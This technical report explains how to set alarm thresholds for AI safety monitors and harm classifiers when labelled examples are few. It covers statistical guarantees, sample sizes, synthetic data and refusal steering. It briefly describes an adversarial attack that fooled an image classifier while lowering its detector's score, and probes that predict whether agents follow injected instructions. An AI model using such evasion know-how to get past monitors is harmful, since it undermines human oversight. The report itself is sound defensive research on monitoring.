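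With so few examples, the result depends on how they are split in half. Tong and colleagues therefore also tried several random splits, training a classifier and setting a threshold on each, then taking a majority vote. In their simulations, this kept the error they were controlling within its limit and made the other error smaller and less variable, but their proof covers only a single split.

### The same idea for prediction intervals

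Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues derived nearly the same rule from conformal prediction in 2025. Their method puts an interval, intended to contain the true value, around each prediction of a simulation model. The user sets a minimum share of true values that the intervals should contain and the confidence of reaching it, rather than an average share. Their software then uses the Beta distribution to find the lowest rank that meets both requirements.

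With 100 calibration examples and a 10% error limit, the standard conformal rule uses the tenth highest score. The new rule at 95% confidence uses the fifth highest, which cuts the average error rate from 9.9% to 5.0%. With 1,000 examples, the two rules use the 100th and about the 85th highest scores, so their error rates differ much less. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues accept that the new intervals may be too wide to be useful when data are scarce, and suggest relaxing either the minimum share or the confidence.

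A team that already has a conformal threshold can run the same calculation in reverse to find the error rate the threshold meets at 95% confidence, such as the 21.6% given earlier for a threshold of 0.41. Reporting this rate next to the average takes no extra effort and gives a team with a single threshold an error rate to plan for.

### Tuning a warning system with 30 examples

Luo and colleagues conclude that 30 examples of dangerous situations are enough to tune a warning system to a provable miss rate of 5%. They note that this looks impossible because, even if a fixed system catches all 30, nobody can certify with high confidence that it misses less than 5%. A system that misses exactly 5% would catch all 30 with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%.

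The two statements concern different probabilities. The method warns about any situation whose suspicion score is at least the lowest score among the 30 dangerous examples. By the rank argument, the next dangerous situation scores below all 30 with probability 1/31, or 3.2%. This is within the 5% limit, but it is an average over possible sets of 30 examples. In 21% of those sets, the resulting threshold has a true miss rate above 5%, so the method gives much less than 95% confidence that the miss rate is within the limit. With 30 examples, the lowest limit that holds with 95% confidence is 9.5%.

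Which probability matters depends on who relies on the system. Luo and colleagues argue that most drivers will face at most one collision, and so care about the chance of a missed warning on a single occasion. A company with a large fleet is more exposed because its failures could happen together. Luo and colleagues attribute this risk to dependence between situations, such as successive moments of one drive, and found little correlation between failures in two driving datasets. But the shared threshold links failures even when the situations are independent. Like the fleet owner, the operator of a widely used AI monitor has good reason to want the high-confidence guarantee.

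The average guarantee needs weaker assumptions than the high-confidence guarantee. It requires each new case to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, but the new cases may depend on one another. The high-confidence guarantee requires the calibration examples to be independent, and Gao points out that exchangeability alone is not enough.

Luo and colleagues make the difference in sample size look larger than it has to be. Their method needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε for a miss rate of ε, while the standard analysis they compare it with needs a number proportional to 1/ε². That analysis uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed rate can differ from the true one. For a 5% limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence, it would require about 600 dangerous examples even if the system caught them all.

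Hoeffding's inequality gives a larger sample size than necessary when the error rate is close to zero. The exact binomial calculation requires 59 examples, and this number grows only in proportion to 1/ε. A guarantee with 95% confidence therefore requires about three times the 19 examples needed for an average guarantee. Tuning requires no extra examples here, since a team would also need 59 to certify a system whose settings were already fixed.

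Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 examples for a 5% limit on the miss rate, somewhat more than the minimum, to keep false positives down. Most of their experiments used about 50. On the driving data, the measured miss rate stayed below the limit, and the false-positive rate was under 1% in many setups.

They also prove that when the number of dangerous examples, *T*, is below the minimum, any warning rule that uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of ε has a false-positive rate of at least 1 − (*T* + 1)ε. The invented example has 10 harmful cases, so guaranteeing a 5% miss rate on average would mean flagging at least 45% of harmless cases.

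With 10 harmful examples, a team can reach an average miss rate of exactly 5% by adding random alarms. The system flags 45% of all cases at random and flags the rest only if they score at least 0.35, the lowest harmful score, so the average miss rate is 0.55 × 1/11. But 3 of the 20 harmless examples also score above 0.35, so the system would flag roughly 53% of harmless cases. The team would do better to accept a 10% limit on the average miss rate, which its 10 harmful examples can support without random alarms.

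### Ties and the strict inequality

Many classifiers produce tied scores, for instance when a language model rates each request from 1 to 10. Both guarantees still hold with ties as long as the inequality is strict. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) relies on this for a detector of adversarial images.

If the alarm also fires when a rating equals the threshold, the guarantee can fail badly. Suppose that 30% of harmless requests get a rating of 7 and none gets a higher one. A calibration set of 20 will almost certainly have 7 as its highest rating. With the threshold at 7, a rule that flags only higher ratings flags no harmless requests, while a rule that also flags 7 flags 30% of them.

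Gao's code originally made this mistake in one test. Gao corrected it before submission and disclosed the change, which did not affect the results because no test score equaled the threshold. Gao also recommends recording how many calibration scores equal the threshold.

The strict rule can be too cautious. If a harmless example with a rating of 10 sets the threshold, no request can trigger an alarm. Luo and colleagues avoid this by breaking ties at random, which brings the error rate closer to its target, but a safety team may then treat two identical requests differently. A classifier with finer scores is usually a better solution.

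### Guarantees for each class and group

Calibrating on harmless examples alone gives a guarantee for harmless cases. Calibrating on a mix of harmless and harmful examples would give a guarantee only for the combined error rate, which can be low even if the system misses every harmful case. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a system that never raises an alarm is wrong only 0.1% of the time.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe the remedy of calibrating each class separately. In the invented example, limiting the average share of harmless cases blocked to 10% gives a threshold of 0.41 from the 20 harmless scores. The same limit on misses gives 0.35 from the 10 harmful scores, with an average miss rate of 1/11, or 9.1%. The team can then block scores above 0.41, pass scores below 0.35 and send everything in between to a reviewer. Only three of the 30 calibration cases fall in between. On average,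 the system blocks at most 10% of harmless cases and passes at most 10% of harmful ones without review.

The same problem arises with groups inside a class. A monitor with an overall false-positive rate of 5% could flag every harmless request in a language that makes up 5% of harmless traffic, and no other harmless requests. The team can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each language, as long as it can identify a request's language at run time. Each language then has to meet the minimum sample size on its own. With a 5% limit for each, ten languages need 190 harmless examples in total for an average guarantee, and 590 for 95% confidence in each language.

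Even then, the chance that at least one of the ten thresholds breaks its limit could be as high as 40%. For 95% confidence in all ten at once, the team can divide δ by ten, which raises the requirement to 104 examples per language. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues had this situation in mind, where even a large dataset can leave only a few examples in each group. Angelopoulos and Bates note that guaranteeing the limit for every possible kind of input is impossible in general.

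### What real calibration sets can support

In an audit of activation monitors, Gao applied the high-confidence rule to four probes. One detects high-stakes requests, and the others predict whether a model will refuse a request, whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction, and whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task. Gao counted independent units, such as distinct requests or task templates, rather than rows of data.

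The table shows which harmless score sets the threshold, counting from the highest, with Gao's 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate in brackets. For comparison, it also shows the rank the conformal rule gives for the same number of units.

| Test | Harmless units | 5% limit, average | 5% limit, 95% confidence | 10% limit, average | 10% limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 3rd | 1st (4.2%) | 7th | 3rd (8.8%) |
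| Refusals | 372 | 18th | 12th (4.8%) | 37th | 28th (9.9%) |
| Injected instructions | 100 | 5th | 2nd (4.7%) | 10th | 5th (8.9%) |
| Web tasks | 23 | 1st | None | 2nd | None |

The first three calibration sets supported thresholds at both limits, although one threshold later exceeded its limit on new data. The web-task policy abstained at both limits. Its 23 templates would have been enough for a conformal threshold at 5%, so whether this monitor could operate depended on which guarantee Gao required.

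With 23 templates, Gao could have certified a limit of 12.2% at 95% confidence, or 10% at 91% confidence. But Gao had fixed the limit and the confidence level in advance, and relaxing either after seeing the shortfall would have defeated the purpose of fixing them.

The choice of unit also affects how many examples count. In the injected-instruction test, the agent attempts each security case ten times. Gao also tried one attempt per case, which left fewer harmless units. Only four of the ten choices of attempt left enough harmless units to set a threshold at the 5% limit, but all ten did at the 10% limit.

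### The error without a guarantee

A limit on false positives does not guarantee a detection rate. Gao had required each monitor to catch at least 80% of positive cases at both the 5% and 10% false-positive limits, and none did. The best monitor for high-stakes requests, which combined a probe with text features, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit. For refusals, the corresponding monitor caught 72% and 78%. The probe for injected instructions caught 2 of 38 cases at the 5% limit.

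More calibration data lets the team use a lower rank, but this may not help. If harmless and harmful scores overlap near the top, any threshold that meets the limit will miss many harmful cases. When Gao moved more of the refusal data into calibration, the monitor still fell short.

Luo and colleagues saw the reverse when they limited misses. With a worse safety score, the miss rate stayed within its limit but false alarms increased. A worse score raises whichever error rate the team has not capped.

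An attacker can also lower the detection rate without affecting the guarantee for normal images, because the attack changes only the attacker's images. Yun and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack, a standard attack. They then designed an attack to fool the image classifier and lower the detector's score at the same time. At a 5% false-positive rate, it succeeded at both on 77% to 79% of the images that the classifier had originally labeled correctly.

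Wan and Yang improve the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms while relying on the existing Neyman–Pearson guarantee. Their detector raises an alarm only if the main score exceeds a Neyman–Pearson threshold and a second, fixed classifier also flags the input. The second classifier can only remove alarms, so the bound on false positives still holds, regardless of how the two classifiers are related. With 50,000 normal images for calibration, the detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks of one type, with 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. The strongest competing method caught 95.56%, with 89 false alarms.

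The second check can also remove correct alarms, and how often it does so can't be estimated from the normal images. Wan and Yang's guarantee for the detection rate therefore requires an independent sample of attacks. A team with 10 harmful examples must meet the same requirement to measure how much harmful content its threshold catches.

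## What to do when there are too few examples for a guarantee

A team with 20 harmless examples needs 39 more to guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. It can accept a looser limit, assume that the scores follow a known distribution, use data from another source, or label more examples.

Accepting the looser limit requires no new assumptions. The team can plan for the 95% upper bounds on the false-alarm rate given earlier, which are 13.9% at a threshold of 0.78 and 21.6% at 0.41. If the system receives 1,000 harmless cases a day, the 21.6% bound means up to 216 false alarms a day.

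### Assuming that the scores are normal

If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, 5% of them lie above μ + 1.645σ. The team doesn't know μ or σ, but it can estimate them. In the invented example, the sample mean is 0.222 and the sample standard deviation is 0.167, which gives a threshold of 0.497. But the estimates vary from sample to sample, and with 20 normal scores this rule sets the threshold too low slightly more than half the time.

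A normal tolerance limit corrects for this by using the sample mean plus *k* sample standard deviations, with *k* large enough that the threshold reaches the true 95th percentile in 95% of samples. The exact value is

*k* = *t* / √*n*

where *t* is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645√*n*. (This distribution accounts for errors in the mean and the standard deviation together.) The table in *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives a *k* of 7.66 for three examples and 4.20 for five. For 10, 20 and 30 examples, *k* is 2.91, 2.40 and 2.22, and it approaches 1.645 as the sample grows.

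With 20 examples, the tolerance limit is 0.623, which catches six of the 10 harmful cases. If an average guarantee is enough, the multiplier falls to 1.77 and the threshold to 0.518, which catches eight. Both thresholds rely on the assumption that scores follow a normal curve, because the ranks of 20 scores alone can't support the 5% limit at 95% confidence.

The result depends heavily on the odd case at 0.78 and on the scale of the scores. The team could just as well fit the curve to the log-odds of the scores and convert the answer back:

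| Scale on which the scores are assumed normal | All 20 scores | Without the case at 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.623 (catches 6 of 10) | 0.451 (catches 9) |
| Log-odds | 0.714 (catches 4) | 0.569 (catches 7) |

The fitted curve is therefore not robust either. The odd case raises the mean and, more importantly, the standard deviation.

A normality check helps only partly. On the original scale, a normal distribution would produce a top score this extreme in fewer than one in 1,000 samples of 20, which is good reason to reject that curve. On the log-odds scale, a normal distribution would do so in about one sample in 50. Without the odd case, neither fit would look obviously wrong, but 19 ordinary scores give little evidence about the shape of the top 5%.

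Assuming the wrong distribution also causes larger errors at stricter limits, and more data doesn't fix this. Suppose that harmless scores follow an exponential distribution, but the team fits a normal distribution to unlimited data. The threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless cases would then flag 7.1%, and the one meant to flag 1% would flag 3.6%.

### Parametric Neyman–Pearson classification

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, assume a normal distribution to avoid the minimum sample size of the rank-based method. Their example is a lung cancer dataset with 181 patients, only 31 of whom have the rarer of two cancers. To limit the error on that class to 5% with 95% confidence, the rank-based method would need 59 patients with the rarer cancer just to set the threshold.

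The method assumes that the features of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution. The two classes may have different means but must share a covariance matrix, so their features vary and correlate in the same way. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, so the scores in each class are normal too. In this report's terms, the ideal threshold for a 5% limit is again the mean score of the harmless examples plus 1.645 standard deviations.

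The method uses upper bounds on the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, because plugging in estimates would break the false-positive limit too often. The bound on the mean comes from held-out harmless scores and the t-distribution. The bound on the standard deviation comes from the pooled covariance of both classes. Harmful examples can therefore help limit false positives, but only because the method assumes that both classes have the same covariance.

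In simulations with three features, a 10% limit and 90% confidence, the parametric method could set a threshold with only 20 examples of the protected class, half of them reserved for the threshold. The rank-based method needs 22 for the threshold alone. But with 2,000 features and 300 examples per class, the parametric method missed 82% of the other class, while the rank-based method missed 25%. The parametric method never exceeded its limit in 1,000 runs, although 10% of runs were allowed to, so its bound on the standard deviation was far too conservative.

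These simulations drew their data from the assumed distributions, so they don't show what happens when the data follow other distributions. A team with a frozen classifier can use a simpler method and apply the tolerance limit directly to its harmless scores. This requires those scores to be normally distributed but assumes nothing about the harmful ones.

### Fitting only the tail

Extreme-value theory replaces the curve for the whole distribution with a curve for its upper end. The team picks a high cut-off *u* and looks at how far the scores above it exceed it. Under broad conditions, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution if the cut-off is high enough. If *m* of *n* scores exceed *u*, the estimated share of harmless cases above a score *x* is

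(*m*/*n*) · (1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale of the excesses, and ξ describes the tail. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit. Setting the expression equal to the target rate α and solving for *x* gives the threshold:

τ = *u* + (σ/ξ) · ((*m*/(*n*α))^ξ − 1)

The difficulty is estimating ξ. In large samples, its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√*m*. If ξ is near zero, 50 exceedances give a standard error of 0.14, which is usable, but four give 0.5, which is too large to tell a heavy tail from a bounded one. With the cut-off at the 90th percentile, getting 50 exceedances takes 500 harmless examples. That is already enough to certify a 1% limit from ranks alone, so tail fitting is mainly useful for stricter limits. Certifying a 0.1% limit from ranks at 95% confidence takes 2,995 examples.

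In the invented example, four scores exceed the cut-off of 0.30, by 0.03, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.48. If the team assumes an exponential tail (shape parameter ξ = 0), its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 0.81. Removing the highest score, 0.78, lowers the threshold to 0.48. With all four scores and the same average excess, the threshold is 0.70 if ξ is −0.5 and 0.89 if ξ is 0.5. A lower cut-off would provide more exceedances, but most of them would be ordinary scores that are little help in estimating the tail.

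### Treating unlabeled traffic as harmless

Instead of assuming a curve, a team can use real scores without labels. If nearly all traffic is harmless, it can treat thousands of unlabeled cases as harmless examples. The hidden harmful cases then take up part of the false-alarm allowance. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, the threshold flags a share α of all traffic, and it catches a share *D* of the harmful cases, the false-positive rate is

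*F* = (α − π*D*)/(1 − π)

Suppose α is 1% and *D* is 90%. With one harmful case in 1,000, the false-positive rate is 0.91%, so the bias hardly matters. With one in 100, the rate is only 0.1%. A rate that low requires a much higher threshold, which usually means missing more harmful cases.

The limit on the average false-positive rate still holds if the harmless traffic is exchangeable with future harmless cases and the harmful cases tend to score high. In the contamination experiments on images described earlier, Bashari and colleagues aimed for a 1% false-positive rate and measured 0.8% when 1% of the calibration data were outliers and 0.5% when 3% were. Removing every outlier would have increased detections by 17% and 55%, respectively. Logs that an older filter has already screened can instead make the threshold too low, because the filter may have removed the highest-scoring harmless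 cases.

A team can also build the score from harmless data alone. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) detect unsafe inputs by measuring how far a language model's activations lie from those of similar safe inputs. On LLaMA3-8B, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.937 without any unsafe examples, compared with 0.972 for a supervised probe. A team that uses such a detector can save all its harmful examples for setting and testing the threshold. In one variant, Chen and colleagues use a small labeled set to adjust the scores for each cluster of inputs. They call this calibration, but those labels help build the score, so the team should not reuse them to set the threshold.

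### Adding model-generated examples

A language model can write a thousand harmless requests in minutes, but they may score differently from real ones. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, limit the damage this can do. Their method, GESPI, takes a target error rate α and an extra amount ε that the user will accept if the synthetic data turn out to be poor. For a threshold on harmless scores, it works like this:

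1. Compute the conformal threshold from the real examples at α.
2. Compute another from the same real examples at the looser limit α + ε.
3. Compute a third from the real and synthetic examples together at α.
4. Use the third threshold if it lies between the first two, and otherwise use whichever of the first two is closer to it.

In the invented example, with α and ε both at 5%, the first two thresholds are 0.78 and 0.41. If the pooled data give a threshold of 0.50, the team uses it and catches eight of the ten harmful cases. If the generated requests are too mild and the pooled threshold is 0.25, the team uses 0.41. The method assumes nothing about the synthetic data, so the average false-positive rate is at most 10% however bad those data are, and it is close to 5% if they match the real data well.

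A small ε would have no effect here. With 20 real examples, the conformal rule gives a threshold of 0.78 until the looser limit reaches about 9.5%, so the synthetic data can change the threshold only if the team accepts at least 4.5 extra percentage points in the worst case.

The protection matters because poor synthetic data can be hard to spot. In an image classification test, Bashari and colleagues generated convincing pictures of Siberian huskies. When they calibrated on those pictures alone, the sets of possible labels contained the right answer only 60% of the time, against a target of 95%. In another test, they combined 10 real proteins with 1,000 synthetic ones to decide which parts of a predicted protein structure to trust. For one protein, they rejected the whole prediction when they used only the real data. With GESPI, they accepted about 14% of it, with an error of about 7%, which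 was above the 5% target but below the worst-case limit of 10%.

An earlier method limits false positives in a similar way but may not protect detection. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) takes a quantile of the synthetic scores and keeps it between two ranks of the real ones. With 20 real and 1,000 synthetic examples, a 5% target and the paper's experimental setting, the threshold can't fall below the second largest real score, which keeps the average false-positive rate at or below 9.5%. But the threshold has no upper limit in this case, so synthetic requests that score far too high could raise it until the system catches nothing. The false-positive guarantee still holds if the team picks synthetic examples because they resemble its real ones. At a 95% target, the method produced informative label sets from 15 real and 1,000 generated images,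 while the real images alone gave sets containing every label.

A model can also label real inputs instead of generating new ones. Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, train on such labels, correct their bias with a small trusted sample, and use a separate trusted sample for the final conformal step. On eight regression benchmarks, this made error rates more even across kinds of input while keeping the overall guarantee. The conformal step still needs enough trusted labels, so the method improves the score more than it reduces the minimum sample size.

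### Learning from related tasks

A company may have plenty of labels for earlier products or languages and only a few for the new one. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, show how to use the earlier labels to help set the new threshold. On one group of earlier tasks, they train a scoring model and a second model that predicts the right threshold from a few examples. On another group, they measure the errors in the second model's predictions and compute a correction. For a new task, they predict a threshold from its few examples and add the correction.

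The method assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the earlier ones used for the correction. Its guarantee is an average over tasks as well as examples, so the error rate could be 5% overall but much higher in one language. The method also replaces the need for many examples with a need for many tasks, because a 5% limit requires at least 19 earlier tasks for the correction step alone.

Fisch and colleagues tested their method on problems with 10 possible labels and 16 examples of each. At a 95% target, standard conformal prediction returned all 10 labels every time because it needs at least 19 examples per class. Their method averaged 3.80 labels for images and 1.65 for relationships between entities in text, and it met the target in both. *Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction* (Park, Cohen and Simeone, 2022) presents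 a method that also learns from other tasks but keeps a separate guarantee for each task, which is closer to what the owner of a single new product wants.

Earlier tasks can help even when the new task has no real labels. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, compare real and synthetic results on past tasks, then widen the synthetic interval for the new task to allow for gaps of that size. They tested this on survey questions about how warmly Americans feel toward various groups, using 33 past tasks and a language model answering in place of the respondents. Intervals based only on the model's answers were too narrow and missed the true averages, while the widened intervals contained them 85% of the time, as intended.

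A safety team could do the same with the 95th percentile of harmless scores. For each language it already serves, it would measure how far the percentile for generated requests fell below the percentile for real requests. It would then raise the generated percentile in the new language by a high quantile of those gaps. This only works if the new language is not unusual compared with the old ones.

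Labeled examples in one language might also help set a threshold in another, since a team can often get the same request in both languages without knowing whether it is harmful. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) uses such unlabeled pairs to carry labeled calibration data from one setting to another, then corrects the remaining mismatch with unlabeled data from the new setting. The guarantee weakens as the measured mismatch grows. In tests on corrupted photographs and satellite images, the method reached reliable coverage without labels in the new setting, but these tests don't show how well it would work across languages.

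### Deciding what to label next

More labels are the only remedy that needs no assumption about curves or borrowed data. Starting from 20 harmless examples, the team would need this many more:

| Limit on false positives | Average guarantee | 95% confidence | 95% confidence, using the second largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 9 | 26 |
| 5% | 0 | 39 | 73 |
| 2% | 29 | 129 | 216 |
| 1% | 79 | 279 | 453 |

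Halving the limit roughly doubles the total number of examples. The last column costs more but protects the threshold from a single odd example.

Limits on misses require much more labeling because harmful cases are rare. To limit the average miss rate to 5%, a team with 10 harmful examples needs nine more. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, finding nine by random review means reading about 9,000 cases. Reviewing only high-scoring cases would be faster, but it would leave out the harmful cases that the classifier misses, so the estimated miss rate would be too low.

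Labeling only high-scoring cases can be a very efficient way to estimate the false-positive rate. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 unlabeled cases score above a threshold of 0.41. If the team labels a random 30 of the 300 and finds that 24 are harmless, it can estimate that about 240 of the 300 are harmless, a false-positive rate of about 2.4%. A random 30 from all 10,000 cases would include only about one above the threshold, too few for a useful estimate. But the 30 high-scoring labels provide no information about harmful cases that score below 0.41.

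High-score labels also help clean a large unlabeled calibration set, as described earlier. Labeling randomly chosen examples instead works poorly, even with more labels. In another outlier-detection test by Bashari and colleagues, the target false-positive rate was 2%, but a small clean set built by labeling 80 random examples gave a rate of only about 0.8%, so the threshold was much stricter than necessary.

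Adding labels near the threshold to the calibration set as if they were chosen at random distorts the threshold. Suppose the team labels 20 more harmless cases, all with scores between 0.41 and 0.60. The 95th percentile is now the third largest of 40 scores, so it rises from 0.41 to near 0.60, even though harmless traffic hasn't changed. The team can correct an estimated error rate by recording each case's chance of selection and weighting the case by the inverse. A case counts as 100 cases if the team labels one in 100 from its group, and as two if it labels half. The rank-based guarantees don't cover a weighted sample, so a team that wants one needs a separate random sample to set the threshold.

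## Choosing the threshold from harmful and harmless examples together

The rules so far set the threshold from one class of examples and use the other class, if at all, to see what the threshold catches. Much few-shot safety work more simply tries every threshold on a small set of harmful and harmless examples and keeps the one with the best overall result. This uses all the labels, but it puts no limit on either error rate, and the threshold tends to perform better on those examples than it will on new cases.

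### What each rule rewards

The rules differ in what they count as best. Accuracy is the share of all examples that the threshold classifies correctly. Two other measures appeared earlier, the Youden index (the detection rate minus the false-positive rate) and F1. In terms of counts, F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of harmful examples flagged, FP the number of harmless examples flagged and FN the number of harmful examples missed. In the invented example, the main candidates compare as follows:

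| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Accuracy | F1 | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 to just below 0.35 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 90% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 0.36 to just below 0.41 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 90% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.41 to just below 0.48 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 93% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.78 to just below 0.80 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 77% | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Accuracy and F1 both peak between 0.41 and 0.48. The Youden index ties between that range and the one starting at 0.33. Removing any one of the 30 examples breaks the tie, with 19 removals leaving the peak in the range starting at 0.41 and 11 in the range starting at 0.33. Removing the harmful case at 0.93, which is not unusual, moves the peak to the lower range, and removing the harmless case at 0.04 moves it to the higher one. F1 is steadier here, but its peak also moves to the lower range if the harmless case at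 0.36 or the one at 0.41 is removed.

When every harmful example scores above every harmless one, any threshold in the gap is perfect by these measures, and the midpoint is a natural choice. Here the two classes overlap. The midpoint between the highest harmless score and the lowest harmful score is 0.565, which catches only seven harmful cases because the odd harmless case at 0.78 raises the midpoint.

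A team that knows its costs can minimize them directly, with the formula given earlier for the expected cost per case. If one case in 1,000 is harmful and the rates in the sample are right, the best threshold depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss:

| One miss costs as much as | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 83 false alarms | 0.78 |
| About 83 to 999 false alarms | 0.41 |
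| More than 999 false alarms | 0.33 |

The Youden index gives the two error rates equal weight. At this base rate, that means treating one miss as equal to 999 false alarms, the ratio at which the thresholds 0.41 and 0.33 tie. A team that maximizes the index may therefore be making a strong choice about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm without intending to.

### F1 when harm is rare or the score is weak

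If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, so that 30% of the cases scoring 0.30 are harmful, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. F1 is twice the number of harmful cases flagged, divided by the sum of the number of cases flagged and the number of harmful cases. Flagging one more case, with probability *p* of being harmful, adds 1 to the denominator and on average 2*p* to the numerator. This raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1.

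If the best F1 is 0.90, the rule flags cases with more than a 45% chance of being harmful. If harm is rare and the best F1 is 0.10, the rule flags anything above 5%, and cases just above that cutoff include about 19 false alarms for every harmful case.

In the extreme case, the score carries no information, so every example has the same probability π of being harmful. Flagging everything then gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). The best threshold is half of that, which is less than π, so flagging everything maximizes F1. This may partly explain why the F1 search by Dang and colleagues so often produced a monitor that rejected every case. In a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.70 is only slightly better.

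### Why the best observed result is too good

A search over thresholds favors the one that happens to suit the examples in hand. A leave-one-out test on the invented example gives an idea of how much this matters. The team removes one example, chooses the threshold from the other 29, classifies the removed example, and repeats this for all 30. When a range of thresholds ties for best, the team takes the lowest. The Youden index falls from 0.85 to 0.75 and F1 from 0.90 to 0.82. Under either rule, the threshold flags the three highest-scoring harmless examples when each is left out, and misses the harmful example at 0.35.

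For a score with no information, the size of the effect has an exact formula. Take *b* harmful and *b* harmless examples, sort them from the highest score down, and walk through the list, going up one step for each harmful example and down one for each harmless example. The best Youden index is the highest point of the walk divided by *b*. All orderings are equally likely, and a standard counting argument (the reflection principle) shows that *C*(2*b*, *b* + *k*) of the *C*(2*b*, *b*) orderings reach height *k*. Adding these up gives an average best index of

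(4ᵇ / *C*(2*b*, *b*) − 1) / 2*b*

| Examples per class | Average best Youden index for a useless score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.08 |

The true index is zero in every row. The same effect occurs with a good classifier, but it is smaller because there is less room for luck. The effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, and it grows if the team also searches over layers or classifiers, because the team then picks the best of many results that vary by chance.

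### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues ran such a search with plenty of data in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). Their method steers a model toward refusing only when a prompt looks harmful. They had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, paired these with 4,050 ordinary instructions, and extracted a direction from the steered model's activations on both. A prompt's score measures how closely its activations align with that direction.

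A grid search then tries combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keeps the one with the best F1 on the same prompts. The search must include direction because harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones at some layers. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best combination was to steer whenever the score at layer 7 was below 0.048. With this rule, the model refused 83% of harmful prompts, up from 19%, and 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Steering on every prompt would have raised these refusal rates to 98% and 92%.

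Across seven models, the steered versions refused 70% to 91% of harmful test prompts and 2% to 7% of harmless ones. With 4,050 examples per class, a search over thresholds would give an uninformative score a Youden index of only about 0.014 by chance, so the wider search probably caused little overfitting. The thresholds do not transfer between models, since useful values lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

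Later results vary much more. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the method on six models and five categories of harm. With it, Gemma-2-9B refused 90% of prompts asking for hate speech but also 20% of harmless prompts. Llama-3.2-3B refused only 10% of prompts for sexual content, which Kasliwal and colleagues attribute to the gate. They were comparing the method with a competing one of their own, but the choice of tests alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

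### A gate for low-resource languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) applies the F1 rule to far fewer examples. Three open models showed a gap in safety training, refusing 88% of harmful prompts in ten languages that are common on the web but only 44% in six that are rare there: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The models' activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts in these six languages, but harmful prompts scored lower than in the common ones, so a threshold that works in English can be too high in Khmer.

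The remedy is to keep the score and change the threshold. Aziz and colleagues compute a harmfulness direction in each of the ten common languages and train a logistic regression on how far a prompt's activations extend along these directions. For each rare language, they choose the threshold with the best F1 on *b* harmful and *b* harmless examples. They tried eight values of *b* from 0 to 64, using the threshold from the common languages when *b* was 0. They repeated the experiments with 10 random seeds and tested on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language.

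One or two examples per class were often enough to improve F1 on the test prompts. The average F1 over all budgets and the six languages was 0.895 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.815 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.720 for Llama-3.1-8B. Flagging every prompt in this test set, which requires no classifier, would give 0.70, close to Llama's average.

With one example per class, the F1 rule barely narrows the choice of threshold. If the harmful example scores higher, every threshold between the two scores gives a perfect F1, so the result depends on how the code breaks ties. If the harmless example scores higher, the best F1 comes from flagging both.

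A useless score can look good on so few examples, so Aziz and colleagues ran a control that replaced the learned directions with a single random direction and set its threshold from the same examples. The learned classifier beat this control at every budget above zero on all three models, with the largest margin on Gemma, which means that tuning the threshold can't explain the result by itself. A random set of ten directions would have been a closer match, because the classifier has ten dimensions and the control has only one.

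The paper's text sets the threshold using only the rare-language examples, but its pseudocode pools them with the training examples from the common languages. In the steering experiments, the common languages supply 2,000 examples per class, so adding 32 more would barely move a pooled threshold. Llama's large improvement with 32 examples therefore suggests that the experiments set the threshold from the rare-language examples alone.

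### What the gate did to steering

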